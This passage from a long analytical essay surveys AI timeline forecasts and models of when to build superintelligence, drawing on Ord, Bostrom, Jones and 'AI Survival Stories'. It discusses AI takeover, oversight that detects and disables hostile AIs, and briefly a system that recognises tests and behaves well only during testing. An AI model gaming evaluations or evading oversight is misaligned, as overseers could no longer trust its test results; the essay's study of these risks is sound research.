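| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 25% | 20% gives 2.5 | 80% gives 40 |
| Relevance to early AGI compared with late | 2 | 0.5 gives 0.8 | 3 gives 5 |
| Yearly growth of safety work | 17.5% | 10% gives 1.7 | 25% gives 6.2 |

The result is most sensitive to the probability of early AGI. The formula uses the odds of early AGI, which rise steeply near certainty, from 4 to 1 at a probability of 80 per cent to 9 to 1 at 90 per cent. The amount of later work can also matter a great deal if late AGI arrives very late. Moving its typical date from 2038 to 2048 raises the central result from 3.3 to 17.

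Unfortunately, the probability is also the input that forecasters keep changing. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR estimated how much research at Anthropic had sped up. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, whose timelines had been the shortest in the group, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

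The growth model is less useful for such short timelines because it assumes a new recruit is equally productive whenever the deadline falls. A student who starts a four-year doctorate now will still be working on it in 2028.

Both models also assume that preventing an AI takeover is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought disputed this, arguing that if AI research is fully automated by 2027, later progress may be so fast that a few people can seize power, and the future could go badly even without an AI takeover. One of its researchers estimated that avoiding a takeover would be 29 per cent more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead, and another estimated 54 per cent. Including these estimates would lower the central result from 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.6. The researchers admitted that they might have ranked the two dates the other way on a different day, so the size of the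 correction is unreliable. But anyone who cares about more than survival should at least include this factor.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord has since moved away from planning around a median. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he argued that most people should spread their probability widely over many years rather than have short or long timelines. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that had doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress, a threshold he chose because most plans need to succeed before AI reaches it. His median was 2038, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

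One of Ord's reasons was that well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The other was that the experts' forecasts are broad. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI soon. At the time of Ord's essay, he thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculated that this meant a 28 per cent chance during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

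Ord wanted governments, academics and civil society to hedge against AI arriving early by giving that possibility more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He compared this to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor can't just pick the more convenient forecast, so the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which will take years to build.

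Ord worried that people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against early AI, and perhaps even betting on it. They could therefore be undervaluing projects that take five years or more, such as founding an organisation, developing a new field or rising to a senior post in government. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value.

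By this reasoning, a slow project is better than an immediate one if, given enough time to pay off, it would be more than 1/(1 − *q*) times as valuable, where *q* is the chance that AI arrives first. For the book, *q* is 0.2, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose half its value, which raises the threshold to 2. He thought some projects were 10 or 100 times better than the alternatives.

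The test makes slow projects look better than they are because it leaves out neglectedness. Ord expected direct work on AI safety to be more neglected now than later, and thought this sometimes mattered more than the risk of finishing too late. He guessed that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after considering them.

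If advanced AI arrives late, that would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections. China may make its own advanced chips, other companies may lead the field, and widespread unemployment could make voters much more supportive of regulation. Plans that rely on friendly contacts at today's leading companies would then be less useful, and it might make more sense to pursue a treaty that now looks politically hopeless.

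### The case for concentrating on the next few years

In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Ord that forecasts should be broad, but still thought most people should focus on early AI. He estimated about a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. He argued that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, and that people can plan for them in detail because less will have changed. He also expected work aimed at early AI to remain fairly useful if AI came late, and thought work aimed at late AI tended to carry over less well if AI came early.

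This last point is the hardest for Ord to answer, because it means that even someone whose median forecast is 2038 loses little by concentrating on early AI. Alignment experiments on today's models give researchers experience they can use for decades. Forethought agreed that such work builds a research community for later, but pointed out that people can't always postpone preparations for late AI without loss. For example, if a safety community in China takes ten years to develop, someone who wants one by 2036 has to start now.

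In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that work on early AI was more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected blanket advice to avoid anything that takes more than a year or two. He recommended specialisation, in which the field as a whole covers every plausible date but each person can concentrate on one. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, even though most of their colleagues are working on next year's models.

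The news since then supports Greenblatt's view. Ord gave the interview in July, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Croxton (2026) found experts for *'I was seriously wrong'* who thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. If there is an 80 per cent chance that AI arrives within five years, a five-year project has to be five times as good as an immediate one. Some projects would pass that test, but far fewer than at Ord's 20 per cent.

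Many of these forecasts were made in response to the same METR estimate, which has a wide range, so they are not independent. This is a reason to change one's odds by less than if as many experts had become worried independently, but not a reason to keep the odds from March. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, so people who want more time might still be able to create it.

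Another commenter in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* disputed Ord's claim that the field was already hedging against early AI. The commenter argued that the field was doing plenty of alignment research, but that this research is less likely to succeed in time the earlier AI arrives, so work to delay AI would be a better hedge. This argument complicates the division of safety work into quick technical work and slow political work, because if AGI is two years away, a slowdown may be the only thing that gives alignment researchers enough time to finish.

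### Was the 2014 advice good?

In 2026 a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's original essay again and asked readers whether, over the past decade, the community should have invested more in its own growth at the expense of research. One reader slightly agreed. He wrote that the community was short of the talent and power that big problems demand, and had several times drawn people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. But he was wary of criticising what he considered a marked success.

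There is better evidence that Ord was right about growth. In the survey of AI safety leaders, those who met in February 2026 broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. More training in 2014 would have helped with that shortage. One respondent thought the greatest need was for experienced people who could found and run organisations, and it takes about a decade to produce them. AI governance is an encouraging example of growth. Ord recalled that about ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

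Ord was probably too pessimistic about specific research. Early work on RLHF, for example, studied the kind of system that companies later built, so it was almost certainly worth at least a tenth as much as the same work today. Doing research also helped the field grow more than his plan implied. A commenter on the essay for the Global Priorities Project had warned that people who do interesting research attract researchers, while those who talk about doing it attract people who like to talk. The people who were doing alignment research in 2016 are now among the field's experienced people, who are in short supply.

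A decade of building capacity would have ended in 2024, leaving nine years for research if AGI arrives in 2033, the median in the February survey, but only three if it arrives in 2027. A donor who followed the advice would have done well in the first case, but a talented researcher who put off alignment work until 2024 would have done badly in the second. No one can observe how a different mix would have turned out, so the scarcity of talent today is only moderate evidence that the field should have recruited more and researched less.

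The importance of the four reasons to start early has changed. Course setting is still urgent for donors, because a mistake may be impossible to correct two years from now, but growth has much less time to compound.

### Dividing the sample options between early and late AI

Each of the five sample options has one version for early AI and one for late AI, so a donor does not have to choose between whole fields.

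| Option | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Experiments on current models by people who already know the field | Basic research and alternatives to today's methods |
| Verified international slowdown | Draft terms that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis | Lasting institutions and broad public support |
| Defensive technology | Installing tools that already exist | Developing new defences |
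| Training new researchers | Short courses for experienced engineers and officials | Doctorates and outreach to students |
| Methods for checking compliance | Inspections and other methods that need no new hardware | Chips that report where they are |

Simple methods for checking compliance may be more useful than they look. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord described how the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear bomber fleets by sawing planes in half on the runway and pulling the pieces apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see. Two countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way, years before anyone had built a chip that reported its location. Each side would still have to worry about chips the other had hidden.

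The foundation may need a different balance from the researchers it pays. Forethought concluded that people who can immediately start work on preventing an AI takeover should concentrate on early AI, but that funders should focus on AI that arrives closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, because that leaves no time to train people or build organisations. This matters less for a foundation with $100 million, which could spend all of it on people who are ready now. Forethought also left the likelihood of each scenario out of its comparison, so a donor who finds the November forecasts convincing should shift towards early AI.

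Given the direct model's central result of 3.3, the foundation should give most of its money to work that helps by 2030. It could keep perhaps a fifth for slow projects that would be many times better if there is time, such as a new research institute. The government will have ministers' attention for only one year, and should use it on the equivalent of the evacuation plan, which is deciding who can order a company to stop a dangerous training run and how officials would know that it had stopped.

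## When to build superintelligence, according to models of delay

Most donors and researchers have to take the arrival date of AGI as given. A government or a leading company may be able to change it, and then has to decide how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but it prolongs the state risks that a safe superintelligence could end. For individuals, these include old age, pandemics and wars.

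Several researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting for decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count only the people alive today or also everyone who might live after them.

### The simplest rule

A minimal model needs only three numbers:

- *R*, the launch risk, is the probability that superintelligence would cause human extinction if someone launched it now.
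- *k* is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk each year.
- *h*, the background hazard, is the yearly risk that continues for as long as superintelligence is not built.

The idea comes from a model Binder published in 2021. The model assumes that a safe superintelligence ends the background hazard, that an unsafe one kills everyone, and that only survival matters.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to wait a little longer. Waiting lowers the launch risk by *kR* a year. It costs *h*(1 − *R*) a year, because people who die in the meantime lose whatever chance of a successful launch they had. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first amount is larger, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

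*kR* = *h*(1 − *R*), which gives *R* = *h*/(*h* + *k*)

Calculus gives the same answer. If the launch risk starts at *R*₀, the chance of surviving both the wait and a launch at time *t* is e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *R*₀e^(−*kt*)). This is highest at:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*R*₀(*h* + *k*)/*h*)

If the launch risk is already below *h*/(*h* + *k*), it is best to launch immediately.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and *k* is 0.25, which cuts the risk by about 22 per cent each year. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left, so the background hazard, the yearly chance of dying, is about 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The best time to launch is then after 6.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 9.1 per cent.

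Humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than any one person is to die. With an illustrative background hazard of 0.1 per cent, launch should wait until its risk has fallen to 0.4 per cent, which takes 19.3 years.

| Launch after | Launch risk | Chance that a typical person survives | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6.8 years | 9.1% | 77% | 90% |
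| 19.3 years | 0.4% | 61% | 98% |

Both calculations use the same forecast about AI. Their dates differ only because one counts individual deaths and the other counts only the end of humanity.

The second standard does not always favour a long delay, because humanity's background hazard may be higher than 0.1 per cent. If it is 1 per cent a year, the best wait in the example falls from 19 years to 10. A government that thought it had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a war each year would therefore want to launch about nine years earlier than is best for humanity as a whole.

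### The case for existing people

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), is the fullest treatment of the individual's side. It takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom had mostly written from an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, and had argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

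Some critics compare AI development to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

The paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

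(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. It also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77 per cent. If one in a hundred did, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

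In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that no decent person would accept such odds. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He had chosen the 1,400-year figure partly to rebut people who had suggested that life expectancy would not rise.

### How long to wait

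The paper then lets safety improve over time. Its formula for the best launch date differs from the simple rule only in that people can still die after a successful launch, at a rate of 1/1,400 a year. In the earlier example, this lengthens the best wait from 6.8 years to 6.9.

The table shows some of the paper's results. One cell differs from the published version, which gives 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year. A commenter who recalculated the table found that the figure should be about 31.4 years.

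| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

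The waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate or slow rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it barely improves, people die while waiting and the danger hardly falls.

Bostrom then changes how he values outcomes. A discount rate of 3 per cent makes each year of life worth 3 per cent less than the previous year. This usually favours a longer wait, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries of life that a successful launch would add but barely reduces the importance of avoiding death soon. Better health and greater wealth after the launch favour an earlier date.

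Each additional year of life may also be worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it immediately. The paper models this with an estimate from health economics, under which ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time.

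| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | Now |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

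In the last column, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years and then falls back to zero, although nothing about AI changes. This is a good example of why Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. The waits in the middle column vary much less, but a wait of 8.4 years there ends with a launch that still has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause once AGI exists

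A year of safety work may achieve more at some times than at others. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the launch risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. It then falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, then 5 per cent and eventually 2 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent today, it is best to pause for 1.3 years after reaching AGI, until the fast progress ends. If the risk is 20 per cent, the best pause is about nine months.

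If AGI could arrive sooner in the same scenario, with a 50 per cent risk today, it would be best, according to the paper, to skip the five years of preparation, reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Skipping the preparation would raise the launch risk from 20 to about 26 per cent, so existing people would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to get superintelligence five years earlier. The strategy also relies on someone pausing when the system is most valuable and rivals are closest behind. Nobody has measured the rates of 70 and 25 per cent. If the burst of progress turned out to be small, hurrying towards it would have wasted the preparation time.

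Tests could improve the decision. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1 and 99 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 20 per cent of the time. The developer then needs a policy that depends on the results, rather than a fixed date.

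In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average launch risk from 20.2 per cent to 17.3. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers can launch sooner when the results are good. The benefit is modest because a single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 10 per cent risk, which passes 90 per cent of the time, from one with a 20 per cent risk, which passes 80 per cent of the time. Real tests could be even less informative if the system recognised them and behaved well only during testing.

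The background hazard might also change. Dangerous uses of AI short of AGI could raise it, which would favour a shorter pause. Better medicine could lower it. Bostrom estimates that if an anti-ageing treatment were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, people could wait 50 years for a safer launch, and fewer would die in that time than die in ten years at today's rate. So if existing people are the only concern, research on ageing is a way to gain time for AI safety.

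### Priority to the worst off

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. An 80-year-old with eight years left has a yearly risk of death of about 12.5 per cent, if we treat the risk as constant. In the simple model, with the launch risk starting at 50 per cent and *k* at 0.25, that person should want to wait 1.6 years, and a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait 8.3 years.

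People who are poor, ill or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the people who are worst off. Bostrom argues that applying this weight would make the best launch date earlier, especially since the old and the sick can't wait for the risk to fall.

Putting the interests of the young first, on the view that someone who reaches 70 has already had a full life, would make the best wait considerably longer. The paper responds that people value old age less because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. It cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

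The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they want to take a gamble that might also kill their grandchildren. Bostrom suggests that such concerns roughly cancel out, because the young also care about their parents and grandparents. But most families would consider the death of a child at 10 a greater loss than the death of a parent at 85.

### Jones on growth, extinction and spending

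In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considered a different benefit of AI, higher incomes. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year that it runs. Society can stop at any time and keep the gains. Unlike Binder and Bostrom, who ask when to start using dangerous AI, Jones therefore asks how long to use it before stopping.

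In Jones's model, another year of AI raises people's consumption by 10 per cent and lowers their chance of survival by 1 per cent. The extra year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a ratio of about six, which rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. By then people would be 55 times richer, but they would have taken a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken about a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

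People would accept much more risk if AI lowered death rates as well as making them richer, because the benefit of extra wealth diminishes faster than the benefit of extra years of life. This explains much of the difference between Jones's more cautious results and Bostrom's. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would extend life has more reason to accept the cautious results, since the remaining benefit is mostly wealth.

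Jones also asked how much to spend on lowering the risk, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that amount is roughly 5 per cent of national output each year. For comparison, Jones estimated that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

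What people would pay to remove a risk is only an upper limit on what is worth spending, since the money might not remove it. Allowing for this, Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year was justified in most of the cases he examined, even when he gave no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion.

In the simple model, doubling the speed of safety progress shortens the best wait for an individual from 6.8 years to 4.7 and raises the chance of surviving from 77 per cent to 85. This result should appeal to both sides of the dispute about delay.

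### Do future generations count?

Bostrom restricts the paper to existing people and leaves the impersonal perspective for future work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and how other civilisations might respond, though he writes that these matter and could change the overall answer.

Many readers thought that leaving out future people made the exercise nearly pointless. One commenter said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not think the person-affecting perspective was correct by itself. He said it might be part of a more complicated view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implies.

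He also said that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. Nearly any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived a long and happy life. This seems right, and the paper's models assign no value to what would be lost in that case.

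Another commenter doubted that people care much about the distant future. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But giving future people a small weight is enough to change the result.

Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showed this by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the optimal wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the launch risk falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case in the paper's basic table.

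Even someone who is mostly selfish could therefore prefer a much later date than the person-affecting ones. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so giving up a little of it allows a long delay and a large gain in safety.

### Consent and fates worse than death

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's whole approach, which he says measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He guesses that an average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

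Häggström also complained that the paper does not mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thought went too far, but he considered the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum.

Bostrom had replied to a similar criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that one can study the best date for superintelligence without saying who should choose it, just as a doctor can work out the risks of an operation without deciding whether the patient should have it. He added that the actual decision would probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process.

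That answers the objection that the paper ignores the patient's wishes, but it exposes a weakness in the analogy. A surgeon operates only on the person who agreed, whereas here one group would accept the operation on behalf of everyone else, including people who would rather face the risks of old age.

Häggström also accused Bostrom of inviting the conclusion that faster is better while preparing a way to avoid responsibility, since he could tell anyone who objected that he was only exploring one perspective. The criticism has some force, because the abstract states the surgery analogy as a plain fact about superintelligence. But the abstract also says which perspective the paper takes, and the conclusion says that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. Häggström worried most that policymakers, and Amodei in particular, would take the paper literally. Amodei has since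 called for slower development, so that fear has not come true in his case.

The models also assume that a failed launch can do nothing worse than end all remaining life, but death is not the worst possible outcome. One commenter feared that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else for ever. If a failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the 97 per cent threshold would fall to 49 per cent. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a launch less dangerous than the models assume.

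### What if waiting does not make AI safer?

Every recommended delay in these models depends on *k*, and nobody knows its value. In the simple model, with a 50 per cent launch risk and a 2.5 per cent background hazard, the best wait is zero if *k* is 0.025, about nine years if *k* is 0.1, and three years if *k* is 1.

Strangely, this implies that someone who has lost hope in alignment research should want to launch sooner than someone who thinks it is going fairly well, unless the launch risk is above 97 per cent. The logic is sound if the only choices are to launch now, launch later or die of old age. Several commenters argued that there are other options, including longevity medicine, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and making humans more intelligent so that they could solve alignment.

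Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait, and the paper calculates how much longer. But as one commenter pointed out, it does not estimate how likely such progress is without superintelligence. Bostrom was doubtful about low-temperature preservation because hardly anyone signs up for it, even though he thought it might already work.

How fast safety progresses is also partly a choice, since governments could spend much more on safety, as Jones recommended. It makes little sense to choose the length of a delay before deciding what people will do with the time.

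### Nobody sets the date

In the models, a single planner can choose the launch date. But several companies and countries are developing AI, and any of them might launch first.

Adding a careless rival to the simple model greatly changes its results. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity faces its usual background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, plus a 10 per cent chance each year that the rival launches an AI that kills everyone. The total hazard is then 10.1 per cent a year, so a careful developer should launch after only 2.2 years, when launching still carries a 29 per cent risk. Even with this best available decision, humanity's chance of survival is 57 per cent, compared with 98 per cent without the rival.

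A pause might remove that danger, or it might make matters worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- It comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- It drives development into secret projects or less cooperative countries.
- It exempts national security, so armed forces take over the work.
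- Computer chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends.
- It becomes permanent, or the system needed to enforce it becomes oppressive.

A commenter replied that several of these scenarios describe a pause that fails, which is a reason to design a better one. This is a fair point about secret development and advances in chips, since a treaty could cover both. But a better design would not reduce the risk of a permanent ban, because more effective enforcement makes one more likely.

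The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most, which is shorter than most of the pauses in his tables. A government moratorium could last longer but might shift the work to the military. An international ban with good inspections would avoid that problem but would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent.

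He also describes a more limited agreement. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were about to appear, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### What the models imply for the five sample options

Each sample option changes a different number in the simple model.

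| Option | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Raises *k*, the speed of safety progress |
| Verified international slowdown | Lowers the chance that a careless rival launches first |
| Defensive technology | Lowers the background hazard from pandemics, wars and other threats |
| Training new researchers | Raises *k* after a few years |
| Methods for checking compliance | Make it harder for a rival to break an agreement in secret |

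If someone launches at the best time, humanity's chance of survival depends on the starting risk and the ratio *h*/*k*. Halving the background hazard therefore raises that chance by the same amount as doubling the speed of safety progress. In the example with no rivals, either change would raise it from 97.7 to 98.7 per cent. But doubling the speed of safety progress shortens the best wait from 19 years to 11, while halving the hazard lengthens it to 22.

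When the careless rival accounts for nearly all of the hazard, protection against pandemics has almost no effect on the result. Halving the chance that the rival launches would raise humanity's chance of survival from 57 to 67 per cent. Doubling the speed of safety progress would have the same effect, but the foundation's $100 million would probably achieve more if spent on compliance checking, which is more neglected. A two-year training programme would produce its first graduates only about two months before the careful developer launched.

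The government's emergency plan should include a pause that could begin when AGI arrives, and should cover how the pause would start and end. Ministers could agree in advance with other countries on which test results would allow work to resume, which would make the pause less likely to become permanent.

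## Working backwards from the ways humanity could survive

The models of delay need a figure for the launch risk, but they do not explain where to get one. One method is to list the ways humanity could survive advanced AI and estimate how likely each is to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
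2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject at least one of the two premises. The three philosophers describe two ways each premise could be false, which gives four "survival stories". They define survival as avoiding, for a few thousand years, extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity could still survive under a government of AIs, provided people kept a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

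### The four stories and the main doubt about each

In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. The main reason to doubt this will happen is that AI has improved steadily as companies have put more money, talent and computing power into it. Even a plateau below superintelligence might not keep humanity safe, because millions of AIs of roughly human ability could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

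In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI more powerful. This is difficult because developers are in a race. Each would gain a great deal by winning, while everyone shares the risk, and a developer that stops leaves its rivals to carry on. A ban also gets harder as people come to depend on AI.

In the alignment story, powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity. This differs from the usual sense of alignment, because it includes an AI that ignores its developers and studies obscure mathematics but excludes one that faithfully obeys a terrorist. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this story mainly because AIs and people would compete for scarce resources and for control. They add that harmless but useless AIs would not end the danger, since companies would resume work on AIs they could exploit.

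In the oversight story, some powerful AIs have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate over the years. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years but only a 14 per cent chance of surviving for 2,000.

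The long period makes all four stories look weaker than they would to someone planning for the next few decades. A 30-year ban would count as a failure, although it might give researchers enough time to solve alignment.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. Its probability is therefore the chance that there is no technical plateau, times the chance that a ban fails if there is no plateau, times the chance that alignment fails if there is no plateau and a ban has failed, times the chance that oversight fails if the other three stories have failed.

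Cappelen and colleagues compare the process to tossing up to four coins, which can have different biases. Humanity tosses each coin only if the previous ones landed tails, and survives if any coin lands heads. The table shows some of their examples, with the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of catastrophe |
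|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Multiplication turns moderate disagreements into enormous ones. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so thinks catastrophe is 6,561 times as likely. Even one person's uncertainty can produce a wide range. Someone who gives each story between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of success should put the risk between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper gives 24 per cent for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

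Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent, and that anyone who puts it lower has to be very confident in the survival stories. In their example, someone sees a 20 per cent chance that AI becomes extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, that person must think alignment or oversight would then work at least 75 per cent of the time.

But getting the total risk below 5 per cent is less demanding than it sounds. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed, each needs only a 53 per cent chance, which is barely more than the moderate optimist assumes. Anyone who takes the doubts seriously can use this calculation to rule out a risk as low as one in ten thousand, but not to determine whether the risk is 3 per cent or 30 per cent.

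### Why safeguards can fail together

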